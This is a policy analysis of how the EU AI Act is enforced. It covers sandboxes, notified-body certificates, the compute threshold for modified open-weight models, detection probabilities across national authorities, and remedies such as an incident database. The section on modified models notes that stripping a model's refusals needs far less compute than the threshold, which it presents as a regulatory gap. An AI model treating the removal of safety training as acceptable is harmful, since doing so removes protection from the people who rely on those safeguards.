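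Countries are more likely to compete through sandboxes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* reports that governments launch them early partly to attract AI businesses, and cites research linking financial sandboxes to more venture investment. Investors may simply like clear rules, so that link isn't evidence of a race to the bottom. But an exit report counts in a company's favour in other countries too, so companies have some reason to look for an easy sandbox.

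### When one country's leniency travels

Free movement of goods and services lets a company that meets EU rules sell across the EU. A lenient decision in one member state may also take effect in the others, depending on the kind of decision.

One national authority's decision that a hiring tool is lawful doesn't bind the others. But a certificate from a notified body, which the provider usually chooses and pays, is valid across the EU for up to five years. As with type approval for diesel cars, a lenient body that certifies a medical device containing AI would affect patients throughout the EU, even in countries with excellent inspectors, because those inspectors would tend to trust the certificate.

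For high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises, the European Union's amendment makes the Commission responsible for any required outside assessment. The Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw the body's mandate at once if the work is poor. The provider still pays the body directly but apparently no longer chooses it. Unfortunately, few systems qualify. Those that do will mostly be biometric systems, while model makers' products in the sectors where certificates matter most, such as medical devices, stay with national authorities.

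No certificate covers dangerous capabilities or loss of control, so lenient certification can't weaken the duties on models. The harm would come from ordinary product failures, which can still kill people.

### Modified open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and train it further. A person who does this becomes a model provider, with duties of their own, if they use enough computing. Commission guidelines from July 2025 set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. If the person can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

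Removing a model's safety training takes far less. A common rule of thumb is that training requires about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a short piece of text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a million tokens of training text:

6 × 10^11 × 10^6 = 6 × 10^17 operations

The threshold, a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, is more than five million times that amount, so someone could strip out a model's refusals without coming close to being covered by the rules for model providers. Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, although the threshold does spare thousands of small companies from duties they couldn't meet. A company that adapts a model to Estonian legal documents, for example, doesn't need a safety team.

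The threshold also affects who supervises the product. A company below it that builds a hiring tool on its modified model is a downstream provider, so national authorities supervise the tool. A company above it becomes a model provider, and the AI Office would apparently also supervise any product the company builds on its own modified model, unless an exception applies. Different authorities could then supervise two similar tools because their makers used different amounts of computing power.

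Divergence in national enforcement can do real harm with modified models, because one model may be used in products in many countries with no large company responsible for it. Authorities would have to find those products one at a time. Somebody who only publishes modified weights may have no duties under the Act, since a model alone isn't an AI system. National authorities, however strict, could do little about that under the Act, though criminal law might help in extreme cases.

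### How likely is it that somebody notices?

Having many authorities should make it more likely that at least one of them notices a fault. If authority 1 has a chance p₁ of noticing it, authority 2 a chance p₂ and so on, and they work independently, then:

chance that at least one notices = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a faulty hiring tool is on sale in five countries, and each country's authority has an independent 20% chance of noticing the fault within a year. The chance that all five miss it is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one notices it is about 67%.

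| Arrangement | Chance that at least one authority notices | Average protection if authorities don't share findings |
|---|---|---|
| Five authorities with a 20% chance each | 67% | 20% |
| Two authorities with a 50% chance each, and three that never look | 75% | 20% |
| Five authorities that all rely on the same documents | 46% | 20% |
| One central office with a 50% chance | 50% | Not applicable |

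If authorities share their findings and act on them, the middle column also shows how protected every applicant is. If they don't share them, applicants are protected only when their own country's authority notices the problem. The gain from having five authorities then disappears, and in the second row, applicants in three countries have no protection.

In the second row, two good authorities and three useless ones do better at detection than five mediocre ones, although the average is the same. Uneven effort doesn't in itself harm detection, as long as the diligent authorities' findings reach everyone else.

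In the third row, the provider's documents reveal the fault only half the time. When they do, each authority has a 40% chance of spotting it, so each still has a 20% chance overall. But adding more authorities could not raise the combined chance above 50%, because they would all read the same incomplete documents. Something similar could happen when several authorities get the same answer about a model from the AI Office or use the same technical standard. Common tests make decisions more consistent, but every authority that uses them will miss the same faults.

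For products, the AI Act handles information sharing reasonably well, because an authority that finds a cross-border breach must notify the others and the provider must correct the system throughout the EU. But the Act doesn't require authorities to share unconfirmed suspicions, so an inspector who notices something strange about a model and runs out of time to investigate has no duty to tell anyone.

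For deployers, the whole calculation fails, because usually only one country's authority has any chance of noticing bad oversight.

### The case for having several authorities

The best evidence for redundancy among regulators is the diesel scandal, in which American regulators exposed Volkswagen and Germany's authority found suspicious software in Fiats that Italy had approved. Neither country's regulators shared the interests that made the home authority reluctant to act. Italy's order against ChatGPT also led to changes for users across the EU.

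Several authorities can also try different methods, and national designs for AI supervision already vary widely. If one approach finds far more faults than the others, other countries could copy it. But countries only learn from one another if somebody compares the results, and there are still no comparable figures even on staffing. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* notes that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes work, although financial regulators have run them since 2016.

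The duties on models have neither benefit, because only the AI Office enforces them. Stan reports that the office's safety unit had 36 people in July. METR, an evaluation group that works almost entirely on the risks of autonomous AI, has about 30, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

A central office can also fail for political reasons. Zenner and Koomen describe a Commission caught between enforcing its rules and courting the governments whose companies it is supposed to hold to account. A trade dispute with Washington could slow every case in Brussels at once, but it would be much less likely to stop a prosecutor in Paris and a regulator in Rome at the same time. The Scientific Panel and outside evaluators are a partial backup for detection because they can report problems the Office misses, but they can't order a company to do anything.

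Centralising enforcement of the model duties was still probably right. Twenty-seven national bodies couldn't each have hired people able to test a frontier model, and a provider would have faced 27 sets of demands for access to its most sensitive secrets, each creating another opportunity for theft. But policymakers still need to work out how to give the central office some of the redundancy that national authorities provide for products.

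### Remedies and their costs

Joint investigations need no new law, because Article 74 already lets authorities and the Commission propose them for high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two countries, with the AI Office as coordinator. They mostly require staff time, which weak authorities lack. Someone also has to find the risk first, so joint investigations are more useful for spreading knowledge of a risk than for detecting it.

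**Shared testing facilities** would help small countries most, and the law already requires the Commission to designate at least one. Computing power is probably the largest cost. Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear plan for how even the AI Office will get enough of it, while Britain's AI Security Institute has priority access to national supercomputers. A single facility would create the problem in the third row of the detection example. Two facilities with different methods would catch more, though at a higher cost.

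Pooling experts could put them on the cases where they are needed. Under the European Union's amendment, the AI Office can appoint specialists from national authorities if those authorities agree. Countries can also call on the Scientific Panel, though they may have to pay its experts at the Commission's rate. However, sharing experts doesn't increase their number, and a country with two AI engineers will be reluctant to send one to Brussels.

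Pay is a large part of the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues put base salaries for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the British institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. Paying twenty engineers the top British rate instead of the top AI Office rate would cost about $1.3 million more a year. That is far less than the fines the Commission can impose, so the Commission's rigid employment rules look like a bigger obstacle than money. The Office may recover its costs from companies that break the rules for AI systems, but only after it does the work.

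**A common incident database** would most directly address the problem of scattered reports. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information authorities already collect under the Act. Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) describes a broader proposal from the nonprofit The Future Society for infrastructure shared across borders. The EU could build on its existing system for reporting cybersecurity problems. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected products have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They file each report once, through a platform that both the national cybersecurity team and ENISA can access.

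The database would hold descriptions of unfixed weaknesses in widely used models, and Pustozerova and colleagues report experts' concerns about leaks and attacks on the reporting system itself. It would also need staff to read the reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a debate over whether companies should have to report near misses too, which would reveal more emerging risks but give authorities more work. A sensible start would be to require near-miss reports only for stolen weights, loss of control and help with weapons, the events that Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm occurs. These should be rare, and the AI Office badly needs to know about them.

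**A separate EU agency** is the most ambitious proposal. Zenner and Koomen want an independent enforcer for the EU's digital laws. They count 171 such laws, enforced by 315 bodies with 597 overlapping mandates. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reported a similar call two weeks earlier. An agency could offer better pay and, unlike the other remedies, would move enforcement further from the Commission's trade and industrial policy.

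Creating an EU AI agency would also take years. The Commission proposed an EU anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021, and it will begin supervising financial companies directly only in 2028. An AI agency proposed in early 2027 and set up on the same schedule would begin supervising around the end of 2033. EU case law also limits how much discretion lawmakers can give an agency. And if the new agency took over everything national authorities do, oversight of products, like that of models, would have a single point of failure. It would be safer for national authorities to keep their power to investigate and act on products in their own markets.

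The database and better pay for evaluators seem the best value. Both could start before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027 and would help the AI Office deal with dangers in the models as well as products. None of the five remedies would do much about a careless deployer in a country whose authority never inspects anyone. Dealing with that deployer requires national inspectors, whom national governments have to pay for.
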